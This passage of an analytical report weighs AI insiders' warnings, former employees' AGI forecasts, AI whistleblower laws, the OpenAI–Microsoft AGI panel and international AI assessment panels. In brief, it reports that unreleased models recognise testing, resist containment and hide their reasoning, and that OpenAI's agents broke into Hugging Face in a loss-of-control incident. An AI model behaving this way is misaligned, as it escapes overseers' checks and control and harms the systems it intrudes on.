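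David Robinson helped write OpenAI's main safety policy and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches before leaving after three and a half years. In an October essay in The Atlantic, he criticised the company for rushing from one launch to the next, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that the company had cancelled its latest model over safety problems and stopped training its most advanced ones.

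In *Scoop* on 24 November, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They told her that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might hold back even when this was costly.

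These people were partly describing what they had seen and partly saying what they expected, and the two deserve different amounts of trust.

| Who | What they reported seeing | What they expected or concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Executives express fear in private; models routinely know when someone is testing them | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade; competition will lead companies to cut corners |
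| Hubinger and Marks | Anthropic has no plan yet for making superintelligence safe; senior staff are more worried | Extinction is possible within years; Hubinger puts it above 10% within a decade |
| Robinson | OpenAI hurries between launches and improves its safeguards after problems appear | This approach guarantees periodic failures |
| Mills's sources | Unreleased models are much stronger, hard to contain in tests and sometimes hide their reasoning | Models much smarter than people would succeed in tricking them |

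Nobody in the table says that AGI exists. According to Mills, the internal models had not yet far surpassed people in virtually every field. That is a higher standard than AGI, so her report leaves open whether an unreleased model is already AGI.

### How much outsiders can check

Evidence from outside Mills's sources supports the claim that the companies have much stronger models in reserve. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results. METR's inspectors had also seen scores showing that Anthropic's internal models were improving faster than its public ones suggested.

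It is less certain how much stronger these models are. In August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as describing a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, but a smaller jump than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. "Far more powerful" could mean that Mills's sources had newer models in mind, or that they were comparing the best private model with a public one that was months old.

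Robinson is a particularly good witness to whether OpenAI rushed its safety work, because he oversaw the reports, but he is less of an authority on what future models will do. Coxon's account of executives' private fears is direct evidence only of what they believe. It weakens the theory that they talk about extinction purely to advertise their products, since they would have little reason to advertise in private.

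It doesn't show that their fears are justified. Axios called the warnings impossible to validate but argued that ignoring people who had seen unreleased models would be reckless. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and was later chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the chance of extinction from smarter-than-human AI at around 50%, at least five times Hubinger's lower limit. Such a wide range among people with inside experience suggests that they haven't all seen the same decisive evidence.

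The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport doubts that insiders' alarm is a reliable signal. He remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. A single unnamed engineer proves little about other insiders, but people may remember the ones who turned out to be right and forget the rest.

### How former insiders' predictions have fared

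Kokotajlo owes much of his reputation to "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story about AI that he published in August 2021. He expected companies to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training a single model, and chatbots to become very popular. He also described ways to get better answers from models by having them reason through many steps. These were impressive predictions to make more than a year before ChatGPT. He was wrong about other things. He expected AI to match human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy only in 2025, but a Meta program ranked in the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022. He also expected propaganda to split the internet into separate ideological territories much more completely than it has.

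Kokotajlo wrote the essay before he joined OpenAI, so its accuracy didn't come from access to the company's secrets. In August 2024, after he had left, he told Fortune (2024) he believed OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI. He knew more by then, but this forecast was less useful because it included no date and no test.

Leopold Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness", a book-length series of essays, in June 2024, a few months after OpenAI fired him over an alleged leak, which he disputes. He called it "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. He estimated that training compute and the efficiency of training methods were each growing roughly threefold a year, or about tenfold combined, and he expected further gains from turning chatbots into agents that could carry out long projects.

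Progress since then has mostly gone in the direction Aschenbrenner described, but the deadline for his main prediction is still a year away. METR found in its October inspection that AI still needed human help with the most important parts of training at Anthropic. The weakest step in his argument was the last, where he inferred from an amount of compute that AI could do a human job. He supported this by comparing earlier models with schoolchildren of different ages. He wrote that he had relied on public information, his own ideas and San Francisco gossip. Readers can therefore judge his essays as an argument by someone who knows the field, without knowing what he saw at OpenAI.

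### AI 2027 and its moving dates

AI 2027, the scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is easier to grade because it gives dates and numbers. In their update for the second quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues judged that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, up from about 65% in their earlier grading.

A delay of a few months matters little to a reader who wants to know whether AGI is years or decades away. A development that the scenario places 20 months after publication would take 22 months at 90% of the pace and 29 months at 70%. If the scenario were otherwise right, it would still have been a remarkably good forecast.

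But its creators are grading their own work. They say the figure depends on which measures they include and how they combine them, and they have dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including several about benchmarks in mid-2025. Their biggest numerical error was about how much the public would worry about AI, and they now wonder whether they should have chosen a different measure. They also lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers at the start of the scenario, which makes later progress harder to compare with it. The percentage doesn't capture their prediction that China would bring its AI projects together under state control by mid-2026, which, as far as they can tell, hasn't happened.

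The parts of the scenario that have already happened were also easier to predict. Later in the scenario, AI begins to automate AI research, and progress then becomes far faster. Accurate predictions about coding tools and revenue in 2026 don't show that this will happen.

Kokotajlo has moved his forecast for AGI both later and earlier. His median was 2028 when AI 2027 appeared, later than the scenario's title suggests. By late 2025 he was saying around 2030, and in 2026 he and his colleagues moved their dates earlier. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a demanding standard. They say their forecasts assume development goes as fast as technically possible. If governments or companies deliberately slow it down, nobody will be able to judge the forecasts just by checking when AGI arrives.

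The group's preferred method for forecasting an earlier milestone, the "automated coder", shows where some of the uncertainty comes from. This is AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes programmers at these companies twice as productive, and that a company will have an automated coder when AI makes them 20 times as productive. He assumes that the gain, meaning the productivity multiplier minus one, doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months.

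If the present multiplier is 4, as Anthropic's staff claimed in the spring, the same calculation gives 13 months. If it is 1.2, close to the upper end of what METR found in its later experiment with programmers, the calculation gives 33 months. Kokotajlo also used the staff surveys to estimate the doubling time, although he chose a slower rate than they implied. So a former insider's forecast rests partly on current insiders' reports of their own productivity, and METR has shown that people can be badly wrong about that.

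Kokotajlo was struck that this method gave him almost the same date as two others, one based on time horizons and one based on revenue. He called the three results independent, but he had supplied the main guesses for all of them. The group acknowledged that its members might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

Former employees have still made better forecasts than the superforecasters of 2022, but so have the enthusiasts in AI Digest's survey. The former employees may have succeeded more because they followed AI closely and were willing to extrapolate its trends than because of anything they saw at work.

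### Who speaks, and what they still know

People who leave a company in protest are likely to be more alarmed than the colleagues who stay, and journalists are more interested in an extinction warning than in an ordinary change of job. Anonymous sources can be unrepresentative too. If the two companies in Mills's report had 10,000 employees between them and only 1% thought the newest models were too dangerous to release, that would still be 100 people, about four times the two dozen sources she had. Her report is good evidence that the worry exists inside both companies, but not of how common it is. An outside body could find out with an anonymous survey of the whole staff.

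Marks's remark that senior staff are more worried is some evidence that the fear is not a fringe view. Senior staff know more about unreleased models, but they have also chosen to stay at a company founded on the belief that AI is dangerous, and many have friends who share that belief.

A former employee's knowledge of a company's models also goes out of date quickly. At METR's latest growth rate, the length of task that the best models can complete triples in about six months. By early December, Coxon's knowledge of Anthropic's models was already old enough for that length to have almost doubled at this rate. Someone who left OpenAI in early 2024 can describe how its executives made decisions then, and may be right that they still make them the same way, but knows little about its current models.

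Former employees can still have conflicts of interest. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund based on his view of AI, which gives him a strong reason to be right but also a reason to persuade other investors. Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes forecasts and recommends regulation, so predicting that AGI will arrive early strengthens its case for regulation. Some critics move to competitors. In a 2025 court filing, the former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov called Altman a person of low integrity, and Fortune (2025) notes that Markov was by then working at Anthropic. Two of the former OpenAI staff who signed the Right to Warn letter, Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, also work there now. They may have moved because they thought Anthropic was safer, but they now share in its success.

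Confidentiality makes all of these problems harder to correct. A former employee can say that a model frightened colleagues but usually can't publish the test that frightened them. METR could at least tell readers that Anthropic had removed evidence, but a former employee who listed what a confidentiality agreement covered might break the agreement. Current employees face the more immediate risk of losing their jobs. In 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers over an alleged leak, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Whatever those three did, their colleagues now have another reason to be careful about talking to reporters.

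### What the law protects

The Right to Warn signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws wouldn't help them because those laws focus on illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared weren't yet regulated. The whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn was more hopeful. In remarks to a reporter, reproduced by Whistleblower Network News, he said that about 45 American states make exceptions on grounds of public policy, which should cover a valid concern about a catastrophe. But an employee who relied on this would need a court to agree, and might already have lost the job.

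Lawmakers have since written rules specifically for AI, or extended existing ones.

| Law | What a protected report can be about | Who can receive it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with power to act |
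| EU AI Act, with the EU's whistleblower directive, since August 2026 | Actual or likely breaches of the Act | The company or the authorities, and in some cases the public |
| Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a supervisor |

SB 53 covers employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who learned about a danger by chance might not qualify. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, such as a model escaping its developer's control. Employees need reasonable grounds for their concern but don't have to prove it. AIWI also praises the law for shifting much of the burden of proof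 to the employer in retaliation cases. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymized yearly summary of the reports, so outsiders may at least learn how often staff raise concerns.

The EU's directive protects current and former employees and contractors. They can go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the public is in imminent danger. But most of the leading developers' researchers work in the United States, and it is doubtful how much a European rule would help someone fired in San Francisco.

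Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would make contracts that waive its protections unenforceable, let employees take their cases to federal court instead of private arbitration, and entitle those who win to double back pay. AIWI's account, which includes events from early 2026, describes the bill as still moving through Congress. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

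A warning about capability could qualify under any of the three, but only as a report of a danger or a broken law. A researcher who found that an unreleased model could help attack a power grid could report a danger. One who knew that a company had publicly understated such a risk could report a breach of SB 53's ban on misleading statements. Under SB 53, though, the report would go to officials, who might never publish what they learned. If a researcher told a newspaper that AGI was two years closer than the company admitted, without evidence of a particular danger or a broken law, probably none of the three would protect them.

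## Panels appointed to give a verdict

An employee can publicly contradict a developer but can't settle the argument. Companies and governments have set up expert panels, hoping that others will accept a joint judgement. A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft gave one of these panels the job of deciding whether AGI had arrived.

### Rights that ended at AGI

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces seven years of announcements about the condition that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI.

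The companies therefore needed a way to tell when OpenAI had achieved AGI, and the definition in OpenAI's charter was too loose for a contract. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that they had agreed on a financial test in 2023. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The agreement itself was secret, so the report relied on documents that OpenAI had given investors.

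The ability to generate $100 billion in profits is a poor definition of AGI. A company could earn that much from a popular chatbot with advertisements, or build a machine that can do any job and earn little because its rivals have one too. The definition makes more sense as a contract term, since it protected investors from losing their rights before OpenAI was able to pay them in full. It still left room for a dispute, because OpenAI could have argued that its systems were capable of generating the profits long before it earned them.

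### The panel of October 2025

OpenAI could originally declare AGI by itself, which made Microsoft uncomfortable, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified*. A new deal in October 2025 required an "independent expert panel" to verify any such declaration. The table compares the terms OpenAI (2025) announced with those Microsoft (2026) announced six months later. Azure is Microsoft's cloud-computing service.

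| What Microsoft had | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap, whatever the technology can do |
| Exclusive right to offer other companies access to OpenAI's models, through Azure | Until AGI | Ended |
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, even after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
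| Rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |

The two companies had reasons to want opposite verdicts. OpenAI was paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. A finding that AGI had arrived would have saved OpenAI $2 billion on every $10 billion of later sales. It would also have let OpenAI sell access to its models through rival clouds and keep new research methods to itself. Microsoft would have recovered roughly $0.5 billion of each lost $2 billion through its stake of about 27% in OpenAI, leaving it about $1.5 billion worse off.

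The panel also could have ruled only after OpenAI declared AGI. It could have rejected a premature claim, but if OpenAI had built AGI and kept quiet, perhaps to avoid regulation, the panel couldn't have said so.

### What the public couldn't see

Neither company named the panel's members or said who would choose them. A week later, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* pointed out that the companies hadn't given any criteria either. OpenAI's announcement doesn't say that a system must learn independently and reason at least as well as a human, although TechRadar thought the deal had made AGI a formal milestone with that requirement. In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged, so they evidently had one, but they didn't publish it with the announcement.

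They also didn't say what the panel would be allowed to examine. To judge a claim about an unreleased model, its members would have needed access to the model and its training data. OpenAI controlled both and stood to gain if the panel confirmed the claim.

In commercial arbitration, each side commonly picks one arbitrator, and those two pick a third. The companies may have planned something similar. Even a secret panel can settle a dispute between two parties who have both read the contract. But if the only announcement had been "verified", outsiders would not have known who the panelists were, what test they had applied, or what evidence they had examined.

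The panel seems never to have received a case to judge. Willison concluded in April 2026 that the clause was dead, because OpenAI's payments had become "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The research rights might in theory still depend on a verdict, but Greg Brockman of OpenAI said in September that the word AGI no longer affected the agreement. The April deal removed a strong financial reason for the two companies to disagree about AGI. It also meant that no panel had to check Brockman's claim when he spoke of "the AGI era" five months later.

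### A report whose chair has the last word

Governments have set up panels with a broader task. After the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montréal, to chair the International AI Safety Report. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026.

The procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) give most of the power to the Chair, who appoints the writers and senior advisers and makes the final decision on the text, including its wording. Governments nominate the members of a separate advisory panel, which comments on drafts. For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list nominees from 29 countries, including China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

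If the nominees disagree, the Chair tries to find a consensus and then decides. Those who still object can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix, but a government's nominee can't block a finding.

Eighteen companies and other industry organisations also reviewed the 2026 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers considered reviewers' comments and adopted those they thought appropriate. The UK government describes a similar process for the 2025 edition and adds that industry and governments had no influence over the content. That can't be literally true if the writers accepted any of their comments, though they were free to reject them. The 2026 edition names the reviewers but doesn't list the changes each one requested, so readers can't tell whether developers' comments corrected errors or softened claims.

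As Chair, Bengio chooses the writers, which matters because he is well known for warning about AI. But he didn't choose only people who agree with him. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who shares his fears, and Arvind Narayanan, who criticizes AI hype. Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers.

### What the 2026 edition found

Bengio and his colleagues assessed "general-purpose AI", meaning systems that can do a wide variety of tasks. Today's chatbots already qualify, so this is a much lower standard than AGI. They found that AI could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. It still failed at some tasks that seem easy, such as counting the objects in a picture.

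They were much less definite about the years to 2030. They thought progress could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI began to speed up AI research. They illustrated this range with four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

The evidence dates from before December 2025, and some of the findings went out of date quickly. If "reliably" means an 80% success rate, the half-hour figure was about 12 times too low within a year, since Todd's forecast of six hours for the end of 2026 looked about right by October. The team publishes shorter updates between editions, including one by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) three months before the full report. These updates can reflect changes in the public evidence, but they can't include evidence that companies keep to themselves.

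For example, Bengio and his colleagues treated research acceleration as something that might happen by 2030. METR's later inspection of Anthropic found that progress there had already sped up after October 2025, though probably not only because of AI. Some of the relevant data may have existed when Bengio's report went to press, but his group had no way to demand it.

### Forty experts for the United Nations

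The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve three-year terms as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. Over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries applied, according to the panel's FAQ. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them for their expertise, with attention to geography and gender, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026.

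The UN General Assembly appointed its artificial intelligence panel by a vote of 117 to 2. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the United States voted against, calling the panel an overreach of the UN's powers. Ukraine abstained because it believed Russia's nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a role in managing a state-owned bank.

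No more than two members of the UN's AI panel may have the same nationality or affiliation. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, but Americans can fill only 5% of the seats. The limit keeps one country from dominating, but it also excludes many people who know the leading developers well. It still allows members from industry, and Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, counts four whose main jobs are at large American technology companies.

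Candidates for the UN Scientific Panel on AI had to disclose their financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep doing so. Members also promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. But Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel's first report contains no declarations of members' interests. The report names the donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much they gave or on what conditions. Readers therefore have little information for deciding whether to discount a member's opinion because of a conflict of interest.

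Tucker and his colleagues say this isn't evidence that anyone has captured the panel. They want a standing committee that could require a member to sit out a discussion. Virginia Dignum, one of these colleagues, served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, so she isn't opposed to having one.

### The panel's first findings

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and finished a preliminary report about three months later, after one in-person meeting and more than 60 online. The panel (2026) found that AI's capabilities were advancing faster than people's ability to measure or govern them. It reported that the best score on FrontierMath had risen from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. It also cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months.

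The panel warned that developers know much more about their models than anyone else, and that government experts mostly see the test data developers choose to share. It concluded that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". The panel has similarly limited access, because its mandate is to analyse existing research and the resolution that created it gives it no right to inspect a company or test an unreleased model.

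Tucker and his colleagues object that the panel criticised developers' assessments of themselves and then relied on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. The objection is only partly fair, because outsiders can also run benchmarks, and METR, which introduced the best-known measure of task length, is not a developer. But OpenAI paid for much of the FrontierMath benchmark and could see most of its answers. The panel should explain how it allows for this conflict of interest, since it warns about such conflicts itself.

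The panel can work faster on a single event. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and by 21 September the panel had published a brief on the incident. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises it. The panel found that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents, especially as the agents became more capable. It separated what had happened from what might happen later, and didn't predict a severe loss of control. Oweke notes that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

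In February, Bengio and his colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control. They meant AI that operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, so the July incident doesn't strictly contradict them, because people did regain control. But a policymaker who had read only the February summary would have been poorly prepared for the incident.

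The two bodies are also less independent of each other than they look. Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Two more members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the 2026 safety report. By Goldman's reasoning about experts who share their sources, agreement between the two bodies is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected bodies would be.

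### Why the climate model is hard to copy

Both bodies invite comparison with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science for governments since 1988.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a full assessment | Six to seven years | About a year | A year, after a preliminary report in three months |
| Governments' power over the text | They approve the summary line by line | Their nominees comment, but the Chair decides | None |
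| How disagreement appears | Stated levels of confidence in each finding | Dissents in footnotes or an appendix | A general note that members need not endorse every point |

The IPCC's slow pace allows several rounds of review, and governments that have approved every line of a summary find it hard to disown later. Oweke adds that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. A cycle that long would be useless for AI. Even at the slowest rate the UN panel cites, one doubling every seven months, the length of the tasks AI can complete would grow more than a thousandfold in six years.

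The larger difference is in the evidence, and a panel of AI experts could copy every IPCC procedure and still have too little to assess. Climate scientists publish thousands of studies a year, and rival teams can check one another's temperature records. But the companies that built the newest AI models hold the best evidence about them, and outsiders may see it months later or not at all.

The IPCC's history suggests that a panel can underestimate change when it must rely on published work. In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea levels would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. It openly left out rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets, because the literature gave no basis for an estimate. In 2013, with more research available, it raised the range to 26 to 82 centimetres. Anyone who had planned a sea wall around the upper end of the first range would have built it too low.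 An AI panel that leaves out whatever companies haven't published could underestimate progress in the same way.

### Whether consensus dilutes the findings

Critics of consensus panels say members keep removing disputed claims until only bland ones are left. Tucker and his colleagues criticize the UN panel for this, since its mandate includes recording disagreements. They expected 40 experts from different fields and regions to disagree, yet its report mostly presents one "broad consensus".

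Bland wording can hide disagreement between panel members. Suppose 20 members were confident that AGI would arrive around 2030 and the other 20 were confident that it would arrive around 2060. All 40 could truthfully sign a statement that the timing is uncertain, but a reader would probably think that each member was unsure. The statement that progress may slow, continue or accelerate has a related weakness, because it can't turn out to be wrong. The 2026 safety report does better where it includes forecasts prepared with the Forecasting Research Institute, because people can eventually score them.

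Defenders of these panels can reply that a panel should give a wide range when the evidence is weak, rather than invent precision. They can also argue that agreement has some value when reviewers with reason to object have read the text. The 2026 safety report states that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary, and that reliable safety testing before release has become harder. Several leading developers reviewed the draft, and both statements stayed in. Their review doesn't amount to endorsement, but it gave any company that could refute either claim a good opportunity to do so.

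The defence is strongest for descriptions of what AI can do now. Because nominees from China and the European Union advised on the same account, a politician can't easily dismiss it as one country's propaganda or one company's advertising. The critics have the better argument about forecasts, including forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

Panels could keep the benefits of agreement without hiding disagreement. The UN panel could collect anonymous probability estimates from its members and publish them all. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested letting a separate advisory council review the annual report and add footnotes. When the General Assembly appointed the members, the UK's representative urged them to agree on how to handle differences of opinion and to publish their procedures. Five months later, Tucker and his colleagues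 were still asking for a published method.

The panel plans a fuller report in 2027, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The General Assembly can decide in a review that year whether the panel should continue on its present terms.
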